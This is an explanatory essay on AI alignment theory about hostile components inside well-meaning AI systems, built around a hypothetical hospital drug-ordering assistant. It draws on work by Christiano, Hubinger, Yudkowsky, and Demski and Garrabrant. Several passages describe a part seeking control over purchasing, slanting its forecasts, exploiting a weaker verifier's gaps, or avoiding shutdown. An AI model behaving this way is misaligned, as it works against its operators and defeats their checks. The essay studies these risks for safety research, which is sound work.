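# Hostile parts inside a well-meaning AI system

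## What a hostile part of an AI system is, and what the dispute is about

A hostile part of an AI system is a process inside the system that selects its outputs to advance a goal that conflicts with what people want. The rest of the system may be aimed at helping people. AI safety researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about how to describe such a system. They call an AI malign if it competently works against people, but not if it merely blunders, and a helpful system with a hostile part fits neither description comfortably.

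The label matters in practice because people can test a faulty machine, find its errors and fix them, but a process that selects its outputs to work against them may do well in the tests and badly afterwards.

### A hospital assistant, in three versions

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to order its drugs. Every night the assistant reads the stock records, forecasts what each ward will use, compares possible orders and sends one to the suppliers. The pharmacist in charge wants the right drugs on the shelves at a reasonable cost, and the assistant as a whole is trying to achieve that. It asks about unclear instructions, reports its own errors and accepts corrections. Now suppose that something inside this assistant is hostile.

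In the planner variant, the problem is in the component that compares possible orders. The hospital trained this planner on past orders, and this gave it an aim nobody chose: among orders that look equally good to the pharmacist, it picks the one that gives it more control over future purchasing. For example, it prefers a long contract that only the assistant can administer to a short one. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, described the general worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence and can end up dominating a system's behaviour.

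The forecaster variant has a sound planner and a strange demand forecaster. The forecaster entertains many hypotheses about what drives demand and gives more weight to those with a good record. One of them has an excellent record. It works by modelling an agent, and that agent picks its forecasts in order to influence whoever uses them. For months the most useful thing it can do is to be right. Then comes a week when the choice of antibiotic matters a great deal, and the forecast is off in just the direction that suits the agent. (The theoretical original of this case is the universal prior, a weighting of all computable hypotheses in which shorter programs count for more.)

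In the team variant, the assistant consists of ten agents. One watches stock, one compares prices, one tracks deliveries, and so on. Nine do their jobs, but the tenth is hostile, perhaps because somebody tampered with it. It slants the reports it passes to the others, which accept them without checking.

On a bad morning at any of the three hospitals, a ward has run short of a drug, although the order looked reasonable when it was sent.

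### Systems, parts and optimizers

The system here means everything that works together to produce the outputs being judged. It can be one model, a model with its search procedure, or a team of agents. The scaffold is the software that connects models to tools, memory and one another so that they work as one system. In the team variant, the system is ten agents plus the scaffold through which they exchange reports.

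Whether an agent counts as a part or a whole system depends on which outputs one is judging. The hostile agent is a part when the hospital is judging the nightly order, but it is a whole system, and not a well-meaning one, when the hospital is judging that agent's own reports.

"Optimization" needs a stricter definition here than in everyday speech. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Because this definition concerns internal structure, behaviour alone does not establish that a system is an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search, because its designer did the searching.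 Similarly, training optimized most image classifiers to make few errors, but they generally do not optimize anything themselves.

The hospital's planner is an optimizer by design, since its job is to compare orders, but nobody designed the objective it came to use. An optimizer that training produces is called an inner optimizer, or a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' term. They use the term for the network itself and warn against picturing a little agent inside it. The planner counts as a part of the assistant only because the assistant also contains other components.

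In all three cases, something selects outputs for an effect the pharmacist would reject. A hostile part need not be an inner optimizer. The tenth agent in the team may be an ordinary language model with bad instructions, and the manipulative hypothesis may do harm inside a forecaster that does not search for anything.

### Hostile or merely faulty

An ordinary fault may harm patients just as much as the hostile cases do. For example, the hospital has opened a dialysis unit and the forecaster has no data on it, so every week its forecast for heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting in the machines, is too low.

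A faulty part and a hostile part respond differently to correction. If the pharmacist adds a fifth to every heparin forecast, the faulty forecaster's shortfall shrinks and stays small, because a fault has no stake in the outcome and does not adapt. A hostile part that gains from the shortage and can observe the correction will lower its forecast to compensate. A log of past orders may not reveal this difference, because it lies in how each part would respond to a change.

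Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made a neighbouring contrast measurable. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose errors serve no goal at all. They put the same task to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two terms:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

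Two forecasters can have the same total squared error but different error-incoherence. If the hospital needs 100 vials and one forecaster always predicts 80, its squared bias is 400, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If another predicts 80 half the time and 120 the other half, its average is right, its variance is 400 and its error-incoherence is 1.

On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI risk, the failures of models such as Sonnet 4 and o4-mini became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, the longer half of a model's attempts showed more incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect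 future failures to include industrial accidents and think the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

That is evidence against assuming that every serious AI failure has a purpose behind it, but it bears only loosely on hostile parts. The forecaster that predicts 80 every time gets the same score whether it is hostile or is missing the dialysis unit. The measurements also concern whole models' answers on standard tasks, and a part that interferes with one order in a thousand would hardly change the average.

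*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

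"Knowingly" is used broadly here to cover any harmful output that has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that therefore lies in the system or its training. The system does not have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple detector, to predict it from the model's internal activations. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that the system could not see, as when an AI jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

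By this test the heparin error is a mistake if the dialysis unit opened last week and nobody told the assistant. It is misalignment if the forecaster had the records but training had taught it to disregard them. Shah and colleagues also describe a lending system that rejects minority applicants too often, which they suggest may happen because "a part of the model" changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. No part of such a system has to be searching for anything, so misalignment in their sense is a much wider class than the hostile part. They leave mistakes outside their plan because mistakes involve no adversary, and they expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work well on them.

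### Intent alignment

Much of the dispute depends on a definition Christiano published in April 2018. An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He later settled on the name intent alignment, which he used in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and skill. A human assistant who misunderstands an instruction or fails to foresee a side effect can still be trying as hard as possible to do what the employer wants, and Christiano would call that assistant aligned.

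In practice, "what H wants" means what the assistant, A, believes H wants, provided A is also trying to find out, for instance by asking when a question is worth asking. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because A was trying to do what H wants and was wrong about what that is. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, A would have to be aiming at what H actually wants, the oranges. A hospital assistant is therefore intent-aligned if it orders the wrong painkiller because it misjudged the pharmacist's preference, but not if it orders the right one because the contract enlarges its own budget.

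Christiano's list of errors that an aligned AI can make includes building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The hospital assistant made this kind of error if it set up its own team of ten agents and got one of them wrong. The definition does not settle whether that faulty agent counts as part of the assistant.

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. He saw no clear way to apply words such as "intention" to an AI system, and he rejected inferring a system's aims from the objective its designers optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that this is what a human wants. The definition is also hard to apply to the hospital, because it refers to a single A and so assumes that somebody has already decided which thing is doing the trying.

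### Benign and malign failures

Two months earlier, in an essay on how to stop machine-learning systems from failing catastrophically even in rare cases, Christiano had divided failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets a situation it does not know how to handle. It may behave erratically, or in ways that serve an outside attacker who exploits the weakness. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal.

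Benign failures, in Christiano's technical sense, create openings for destruction but do not systematically disfavour human values. He grants that they may threaten human survival when the stakes are high enough, just as human incompetence may. Malign failures, by contrast, favour whatever goals AI systems tend to pursue when they fail.

A toy case from Hubinger and colleagues illustrates the contrast between benign and malign failure. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it wanders around ineffectively, it has failed benignly. If it travels efficiently to the nearest red object, it has kept its skill but is pursuing the wrong goal, which is the structure of a malign failure even though no one is harmed.

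Christiano used the distinction to decide which failures to work on. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely and might be avoidable even in the worst case, and he concentrated on finding a guarantee against those.

He also admitted that the line is not always clear. Suppose an AI predicts a person's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search becomes adversarial, because the AI has every incentive to use its intelligence in ways that conflict with what the person really wants. The original error was ordinary incompetence, but the outcome systematically disfavours human values. Christiano hoped that designers could draw the line more sharply by aiming for corrigible AI, meaning AI that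 stays open to human correction, but he called this hope highly speculative.

The hospital assistant's failure is also hard to classify as benign or malign, but for a different reason. Christiano's example involves a single chain of reasoning that starts with a mistake and ends in a misdirected search, whereas the hospital assistant runs two processes with different aims side by side. The assistant as a whole was trying to serve the pharmacist and lacked the skill to notice what its planner, its forecaster or its tenth agent was doing, which sounds like a benign failure. But intelligence inside the assistant was pursuing an unintended goal when it selected the order that caused the shortage, which is how Christiano describes a malign failure.

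His remark about outside attackers fits some versions better than others. One could call the tenth agent an intruder, count only the other nine as the system, and say that an attacker exploited a weakness. The manipulative hypothesis is harder to treat as an outsider, because the forecaster itself computes the forecasts of the agent it models, and that agent may exist nowhere else. The planner case involves no outsider at all, since the hospital trained the planner and runs it.

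Christiano's two terms also apply to failures, while the dispute is about systems, including those that have not failed yet. Evidence can bear on the dispute if we compare two hospital assistants. Each, as a whole, is trying to do what the pharmacist wants, and each produced the same number of bad orders in last year's tests, but one contains a faulty part and the other a hostile part. What should the pharmacist expect to differ between them when the orders grow larger, when she checks them less often, or when every component becomes more capable? Is any difference a fact about the whole assistant or only about the part?

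## The view that a system is judged by what the whole is trying to do

On one view, the difference between the two hospital assistants lies in the part. Both assistants are benign because both are trying to order the right drugs, but one has a dangerous weakness that somebody should repair. People already talk this way about institutions. If a hospital director unknowingly employs an embezzler, people say that she runs a badly supervised hospital, but they don't call her a thief.

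The best support for this view comes from Christiano's writings, though he had other cases in mind. He compared benign failures, including those that "serve an external attacker", to security vulnerabilities. Someone who breaks into a pharmacy's computer can do terrible things with it, but the bad goal is the intruder's. If a hostile part is like an intruder, the rest of the assistant is at fault only for failing to notice or resist it.

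### The window

Christiano defended a narrow meaning of "benign" in the comments on a post by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. Her post described a disagreement between him and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) over whether researchers should try to align the "messy" systems that machine learning finds or develop AI on principles they understand. Christiano wanted a general method for aligning messy systems. It would take what a research programme had produced, such as its hardware and training algorithms, and turn it into a benign AI about as capable as the one the programme would have built anyway. He wanted the extra effort this required to grow more slowly than the effort behind the programme itself.

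Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had often commented on Christiano's proposals, asked what such a recipe would have to guarantee. He worried about people who must read possibly adversarial messages from superintelligent AIs, under time pressure, while still working out what they value. Dai thought an AI clearly could not be benign if it caused such a person to reach false philosophical conclusions, whether through its own actions or by letting other AIs' adversarial messages through. He doubted that Christiano could show that any particular AI would avoid this, because people understand so little about philosophical progress. The alternative he saw was a lower burden of proof, under which an AI counts as benign until somebody shows that it leads its user astray.

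Christiano wrote that an AI that lets the messages through is "definitely benign on my accounting". He said a window is benign too, but it "won't protect you from inputs that will drive you crazy". He treated how well the user does in a conflict with hostile AIs as a separate question, and hoped that someone with an AI both benign and powerful might be OK.

He judged the AI's own actions by what the AI was trying to do. He wanted to call an AI benign if it is trying to help its user deliberate in the way the user prefers, even though the deliberation may still go wrong, as it can without any AI. He added that if a user preferred to wait, a benign AI would try to secure the user's option to deliberate later. He explained that "malign" just means "actively optimizing for something bad", so an AI that isn't malign can still blow up the world through incompetence.

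This reply makes Dai's burden of proof much lighter, because people can ask whether an AI is working to instil false philosophical conclusions without knowing which conclusions are true. But Christiano was not certain that "benign" made sense as an abstraction, and he suggested returning to the disagreement once his research was further along and he knew whether it did.

Zhu (2018) applies the same standard in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research programme that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views. Zhu considers an assistant that accidentally persuades its user to become a suicide bomber while thinking only in ways the user approves of. Zhu calls this a potentially severe problem but says the programme does not aim to prevent it, since a very capable human assistant could do the same. Zhu responds to the worry that many subtle mistakes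 might add up to a catastrophe by saying that people make subtle mistakes too. The programme aims only for an assistant that is not trying to cause a catastrophe.

### Why the standard is so narrow

An AI can meet this standard and still blow up the world, so the standard needs a good defence. Christiano's defence is practical. He wanted to separate the failures that researchers might be able to rule out completely from those they cannot.

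Testing will never find every benign failure. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure of a system takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate the twentieth takes about twelve days and the thirtieth about 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will keep producing failures that testers never reached. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organization FAR.AI, all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, even those with superhuman skill in a narrow domain. None of them would have counted as benign if the word meant "free of exploitable weaknesses".

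People can live with many of these failures as long as they can correct them. Learning theory makes this precise with the notion of regret. Let $R_T$ be the total amount by which a system has done worse, over $T$ decisions, than the best rule in some comparison class. A learner has a useful guarantee if

$$\frac{R_T}{T} \to 0,$$

which means that its average shortfall per decision vanishes as decisions accumulate. When the hospital opens its dialysis unit, the forecaster gets heparin wrong, learns from the shortage and improves. Christiano thought the evidence was consistent with neural networks enjoying a guarantee of this sort in practice, provided that training continues as conditions change.

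The guarantee doesn't limit when bad decisions happen, so a thousand could still come in a row. It also helps only if the system survives its mistakes and learns from them. Christiano's harder problem was a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. This is why he treated malign failures differently. They are dangerous on their own, while a benign failure becomes a catastrophe only if there is a dangerous situation or an enemy.

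Christiano had several reasons to think that malign failures might be avoidable even in the worst case. He saw pursuing an inhuman goal, such as acquiring and protecting resources, as a very specific behavior that goes beyond solving hard problems. To avoid it, a system has to stay well away from actions optimized to break its own training, but it doesn't have to match human preferences exactly. He thought that a large space of possible models would stay away from such actions.

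His remaining reason was that a malign failure requires intelligence, which a model gets from training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network step by step to do better on its training data. It does not adjust a component that never does anything on those data, so such a component cannot become intelligent. A malign failure therefore has to reuse machinery that was already running during training. Researchers might find signs of it in ordinary behaviour, whereas a gap in the system's knowledge need not leave any. Christiano warned that this argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

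A critic in another online discussion doubted that people could isolate the risk of catastrophe in this way. If they use AI for something big, such as preventing nuclear war, all of the AI's reasoning bears on avoiding catastrophe. Splitting the work into small decisions and taking votes protects against scattered errors, but not against many decisions going wrong in the same direction. The wide margin Christiano hoped for may be hardest to keep in the tasks where it matters most.

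Even if Christiano's argument succeeds, it does not favour calling a hostile part a mere vulnerability. The hospital's planner is intelligent, repeatedly favours its own control over purchasing, and does so with abilities it acquired in training. These features are why malign failures were worth a guarantee. Zhu's guide lists "subversive subagents", also called daemons, among the programme's most important open problems because they could make the overall agent subversive. Christiano's reasons for a narrow standard support concentrating on one kind of failure, but they do not justify looking for it only in the system as a whole and not within its components.

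### From an outside attacker to a part the system runs

The hospital assistant may have created its hostile part. It supplies the part's computation, could perhaps have discovered the part, and acts on its advice. The director with the embezzler is in much the same position. She hired him, pays him, could have checked his books, and signs what he puts in front of her. Yet she is negligent at worst, so none of these facts automatically turns good motives into bad ones. They do affect how well the comparison with a security flaw works, because a flaw, like a window, plays no part in producing what comes through it.

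The fact that people built the hostile part matters mainly when choosing a remedy. In a discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, one participant argued that securing a system against a far more powerful adversarial AI should be a last resort, since people could limit the AI's power or decline to build it. Another replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doesn't think it's easy to avoid building powerful adversarial optimizers, because people may create one by accident. The hospital can't get rid of burglars, but it may be able to replace its planner with one that has no aims of its own. Treating the planner as a burglar encourages the hospital to harden everything around the planner, when replacing it might be better.

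A larger difference is that a hostile part uses the system's own computation. An outside attacker doesn't run on the hospital's model, so installing a better one makes the attacker no cleverer and may help the assistant resist it. But a hostile part that runs on the same model gets the upgrade too. Christiano's hope that a benign and powerful AI would be enough then depends on whether the assistant's ability to detect the part grows faster than the part's ability to hide. The pharmacist would expect an assistant whose only problem is incompetence to become safer as it becomes more capable, but she can't expect that of an assistant with a hostile part.

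It is harder to judge what the assistant could have known. Ignorance is an excuse under Christiano's definition of alignment, but Zhu reports that Christiano ultimately wanted to preserve a stronger property, something like alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. An assistant with that caution would inspect its own components whenever a check was easy and the stakes were high. An assistant that never thinks of checking may still mean well, but it lacks the stronger property. Ignorance no longer excuses the assistant if it discovers what the planner is doing and keeps using it because the orders look good.

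The window comparison stops being useful once the assistant acts on the part's advice. Someone looking through a window can still judge the view for herself. The pharmacist may never see the forecast, because the assistant has already turned it into an order and endorsed it. Security engineers call a hijacked server compromised and stop trusting what it sends, without attributing any motive to it. A defender of the narrow view can likewise say that the assistant's output is compromised even though its motives are benign. This seems right, but it makes "benign" a poor guide to whether the pharmacist should send the order.

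The director comparison also assumes that the director has aims of her own, separate from the embezzler's. The team variant is similar, since the other nine agents would still be trying to stock the shelves if the tenth were removed. The planner is a harder case because the assistant pursues every aim by choosing among orders. The planner follows the pharmacist's wishes as far as she can see and uses its own aim to break ties. One can still call the assistant well-meaning on the whole, but only by weighing two aims within a single process and deciding that the better one dominates.

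Weighing a system's good parts against its hostile ones can mislead, though. A commenter once asked Christiano about an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and the remaining 1% on working out how and whether to turn on its overseers. Christiano agreed that an agent which merely appears aligned for instrumental reasons is incorrigible, so the 99% does not make this one corrigible. The deciding fact seems to be that the agent's good conduct serves its hostile goal. The good conduct of the nine honest agents in the hospital does not serve the tenth agent's plan, and they gain nothing from that plan.

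A system made entirely of well-meaning parts can still go wrong, which is a good reason to judge the whole as well as its parts. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views as a subgoal, and another pursues it competently without knowing its purpose, perhaps by counting every view three times. Inspecting each agent separately would not reveal a hostile one. Dai raised a similar worry that methods for aligning the products of two separate research programmes might not work for a system that combines them. Christiano expected to handle most such combinations but accepted that some interactions would create new problems.

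### A slightly wrong goal and a strong search

Christiano's own hard case, the strong search guided by a slightly wrong prediction of a person's preferences, involves no intruder and no planner with an odd history. Write $U(x)$ for how good an order $x$ really is by the pharmacist's lights, and $e(x)$ for the error in the AI's prediction. The assistant chooses

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,U(x) + e(x)\,].$$

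The search rewards a high error exactly as much as a good order.

Suppose the assistant scores orders out of 10 and gets every score right except on one order in a million. It gives each of those a perfect 10, although the pharmacist would give it 0, and no real order deserves more than 9. The average error is a hundred-thousandth of a point, which no ordinary test would notice. If the assistant compares $n$ randomly drawn orders, the chance that at least one is of the bad kind is

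$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

The chance that the candidates include a bad order is about one in 10,000 with 100 orders and above 99.99% with ten million. Whenever they include one, the assistant picks it. The only difference between the two cases is that the second uses a stronger search with the same model of her preferences.

Every component here does its intended job. The predictor is meant to be accurate, and the search is meant to find orders the pharmacist is predicted to want. Yet the search selects orders for a goal that conflicts with what she really wants, so it fits the definition of a hostile part. The assistant therefore fits only one of Christiano's two descriptions of the good case, because it is trying to do what the pharmacist wants, as far as it can tell, but is also actively optimizing for something bad. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano discussed a translation program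 that models how people rate translations and then picks the one with the highest predicted rating. He thought this kind of case might well be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal.

Weakening the search would help, but it would also limit performance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares systems that optimize for an overseer's approval with systems that imitate human demonstrations. An optimizing system may learn to trick the human, and adding an AI overseer does not protect against situations that fool both. An imitator mostly risks fitting its examples too closely, which the article calls "a relatively benign failure mode". But imitation is limited to roughly human performance, and training may still produce an inner objective.

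Christiano preferred to change what the system aims for. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He argued that an AI with a roughly correct picture of people's preferences will ask them what to do and will not manipulate them, so they can correct its remaining mistakes. A corrigible hospital assistant would question a strange order before sending it. But a strong search for orders the pharmacist would approve can also find orders that only look routine.

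Yudkowsky expected any learned function to contain "weird squiggles", places where it goes wrong on inputs that look typical, and he did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He argued that a system under strong optimization will produce the unusual inputs that expose them. Christiano replied that developers would train the system on those unusual inputs, and that the remaining errors would be tolerable if the system stayed well away from anything irreversible. This reply holds only if the errors appear while somebody can still correct them and no earlier error prevents correction.

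## The view that no part of a system may work against people

Christiano would handle a slightly wrong search by keeping its mistakes correctable until somebody notices them. On a stricter view, the hospital went wrong earlier, when it started running a search that could work against the pharmacist. This would be wrong even if the rest of the assistant behaved well and the hospital's checks might have caught the bad order.

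### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states the stricter view most clearly. Arbital is an online encyclopedia whose articles on AI alignment are mostly Yudkowsky's work. In this entry, he proposes the rule that an advanced AI's design should never bring the operators and the AI into conflict. A companion entry, *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, says more bluntly that people should never build a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.

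Yudkowsky first argues that an AI's designers are responsible for everything it computes, because every instruction it executes follows from their choices. This remains true if the AI rewrites its own code, because the original code caused the rewriting. If one of those computations searches for ways to hurt people, the designers have already done something foolish, even if the search never finds one. At the very least they are wasting computing power, which he compares to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast down.

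This argument is stronger against some hostile parts than others. The hospital caused its planner's aim by choosing the training data, but nobody there chose the aim or knew about it, and people who cause something unknowingly are not always foolish. The charge of foolishness is fair once somebody has discovered the aim, or has good reason to expect one, and leaves the planner running behind extra checks.

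Suppose the designers know that part of their AI is searching for a way out, and they rely on barriers to contain it. Their plan works only if the search fails, so they have to block every route the AI might consider. Arbital gives two exotic examples: the AI might send phone signals by controlling how it uses its memory, or it might persuade its operators to let it out. Yudkowsky worries more about routes that no person would think of.

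A hostile part can aim for such gaps, while a faulty part hits them only by chance. Suppose an order can be wrong in 100 ways and the pharmacist's checks catch 99 of them. A fault that makes an order wrong in a random way gets past her 1% of the time. A hostile planner with a good model of her checks gets past her every time, because it picks the one way they miss.

Yudkowsky still wants designers to use safeguards. Nuclear power plants have containment shells in case the core melts down, but nobody plans to let the core melt down and rely on the shell. Similarly, he would keep an AI under development off the internet while designing it as if it might get access at any moment. A safeguard that the plan never needs can also reveal mistakes in the design. If an AI that was supposed to have no interest in escaping tries to escape, the designers learn that one of their assumptions is false and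 can look for it.

The rule gives designers an order of preference among safety measures. They can direct an AI so that it wants the right thing in some domain, limit it so that it doesn't think about the domain at all, or oppose it by preventing it from succeeding. Arbital treats opposition as strictly a fallback. The hospital could direct its planner by training it to value contracts as the pharmacist does. It could limit the planner by letting it choose quantities but not contracts, though the hospital would then miss some good long contracts. Or it could oppose the planner by letting it rank contracts freely and having a second program throw out the self-serving ones. A hospital that relies on this second program breaks the rule, even if the program has caught every bad contract so far.

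### Parts that outgrow their checks

The second program works only while it is clever enough to see through the planner. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this dependence to argue generally against designs whose parts conflict. The paper studies agents that are made of parts and belong to the world they act on, and warns that such agents face threats from within as well as from outside.

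In a 2018 post, *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant had named the property that these designs lack, which is robustness to relative scale. A design has this property if it doesn't depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. He imagined an AI in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes more capable and the verifier doesn't, the suggester may find plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Demski and Garrabrant give generative adversarial networks as an existing example. Engineers train two networks against each other, and the training can fail if one becomes too strong, because no useful training signal remains.

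They conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless its designers have a strong account of why it always can. That condition is demanding because, if the hospital upgraded its planner in March and its checking program in June, the account would still have to hold in April, when the old checking program would be checking the new planner.

Testing might seem to provide one. A commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about the relative-scale requirement because strong empirical evidence often seemed to be available. Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to explain why watching a system is a poor basis for trust. Somebody wants a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. She can't understand the code, so she can only watch the output. Among programs of length $L$, some print 1 for a long time and then print 0.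 Let $BB(L)$ be the longest such wait. To be certain about a random program of that length, she would have to see $BB(L)$ ones, and $BB(L)$ grows faster than any computable function. Averaging doesn't rescue her. Even if all the other programs are easy cases, the average wait is about

$$\frac{BB(L)}{\exp(L)},$$

which still outgrows every computable function.

The result concerns complete certainty about arbitrary programs. A hospital can accept less than certainty, and it may be able to examine how its planner works as well as the orders it gives. Still, a long run of good orders is weak evidence that the planner isn't hostile, because a hostile planner could also give good orders until a particular opportunity came up.

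Garrabrant thought robustness to scale was very hard to achieve, and he did not treat it as a requirement. He accepted that people may have to rely on systems without it, as long as they know they are doing so and take care not to push those systems too far.

### "Not evil" as a property that survives combination

Christiano's standard for a whole AI was so permissive that even a window could meet it, but he also took an interest in its parts. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of research directions for funding, he asked for invariants that would help people analyse AI systems built from simpler parts. An invariant here is a property that survives combining the parts. He was especially interested in invariants like "not evil", as opposed to "aligned with human interests".

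A critique by Yudkowsky, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies, suggests why the weaker property may be easier to preserve. Yudkowsky imagined good people who each operate one element of a huge computing machine without seeing what the machine computes. Their goodness doesn't make the machine good, because they can't apply their values to something they don't understand. Likewise, a component that counts boxes of heparin can't judge whether the whole order serves patients, but it can still refrain from working against them.

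Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He would therefore build weak agents with no problematic optimization inside them, combine them in a way that improved their abilities without adding any, and repeat the process. One can write this as an induction. Let $N(S)$ mean that nothing in system $S$ optimizes against people, let $S_0$ be the first weak agent, and let $S_{k+1}$ be a combination of copies of $S_k$. Then Christiano needs $N(S_0)$ to be true, and he needs every combining step to satisfy

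$$N(S_k) \Rightarrow N(S_{k+1}).$$

If even one component of $S_3$ works against people, $N(S_3)$ is false, and the argument no longer gives any assurance about $S_4$ or any later system. Anyone who hopes to establish safety this way therefore has a good reason to tolerate no hostile part, however well the whole system seems to behave.

The combining step may be the harder one to secure. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes how a group of corrigible agents can produce incorrigible behaviour by accident. The group asks what the user wants, and then which behaviour is best according to the answer. The second question starts the same kind of search as in his hard case, even though both questions seem harmless. The group may also select for certain patterns of behaviour as they spread from agent to agent, and these patterns could themselves become powerful and incorrigible.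 Christiano thought the human operator would have to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and he was counting on theoretical progress to provide that knowledge.

Nayebi (2026) lists a similar condition, "corrigible progeny", among the requirements for an agent that accepts shutdown. Under this condition, any sub-agents or successors that the agent builds must also respect shutdown commands. The condition would apply if the hospital assistant set up its own team of ten agents. It would not cover the planner, because the hospital built the planner itself.

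### A failed design and a malign system

These arguments support the claim that a hostile part is a design failure. None of these authors argues that a hostile part makes the whole system malign, though people can easily move from the first claim to the second.

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that once a computation starts looking for a way to outwit people, "the design and methodology has already failed". His argument from responsibility is about the people who built the AI, and he doesn't call the AI as a whole malign. Demski and Garrabrant want a unified system that doesn't work against itself. They worry about subsystems that are unaligned with the goals of Emmy, the imaginary agent in their illustrations, a worry that makes sense only if Emmy has goals the subsystems don't share.

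Christiano's induction comes closest to the second claim. A system with a hostile part contains malign optimization by the definition he gave Dai. But the hostile part only removes the argument that the system is not evil, without proving that it is.

A failed design doesn't make the whole system malign without a further premise, such as that a system has whatever aims any of its parts has. Yudkowsky's critique at MIRI adapts a counterexample to this premise from the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for producing Chinese replies. Searle denied that anything there understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can, and he adds that the person inside has no power to express a personal taste in restaurant orders. The person's preferences don't become the room's. The hospital's planner has much more influence because it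 chooses the orders, but then the case against the assistant depends on how much influence the planner has, not simply on its presence.

The distinction affects what the pharmacist should do when she learns about the planner. If the design has failed, she should stop using the planner and find out how it acquired that aim in training. If the whole assistant is malign, she should also distrust its stock counts, its error reports and any help it offers with the repair. She may want to check all of these anyway, but a hostile planner alone doesn't show that they are deliberately misleading, and they may be her best evidence about what went wrong.

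### Unwanted searches inside useful ones

A rule against hostile searches is hard to follow if useful searches lead to hostile ones, and Arbital concedes that by default they often do. For example, an AI that searches widely for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is smart enough, also search for ways to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

Yudkowsky considers several fixes and finds a new problem with each. If designers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it wants nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever the operators want to press it, it wants the operators not to want to. If they make it want to shut down after the button is pressed, it wants to create another agent to finish its task. If they try to keep it from thinking about the button, a general search for good explanations of the world may well find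 the button anyway, because the best explanation includes it. He calls implementing his own principle a major open problem.

The most helpful reply is to define carefully what the rule forbids. A literal ban on searching for ways to hurt people would stop a hospital's security team from listing the ways into the pharmacy so that it can lock them. It would also stop a planner from considering a harmful order, which it may have to do in order to reject it. But the security team has no conflicting goal, so it isn't a hostile part. A planner can also be useful without exploring every option. People usually build on methods that have worked for them before, and they don't hire a skilled swindler to write them a persuasive plan if they know that the swindler could fool them.

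This reply doesn't resolve the coffee case, in which the AI looks for ways to avoid shutdown because they help it fetch coffee. Designers can keep the non-adversarial principle as an aim even if they don't yet know how to achieve it, but it is harder to use for classifying systems. If capable planners generally contain some search of this kind, calling them all malign would no longer help the pharmacist tell a dangerous assistant from a useful one.

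### Whether parts would have long-term goals

Demski and Garrabrant expected conflict between parts partly because large tasks have to be divided. An agent that builds houses might start a sub-agent to build the stairs, and if the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it may sacrifice the rest of the house for them. They wanted subgoals to "point back" to the main goal. But a sub-agent that held the whole goal would be another house-builder, so dividing the task would achieve nothing.

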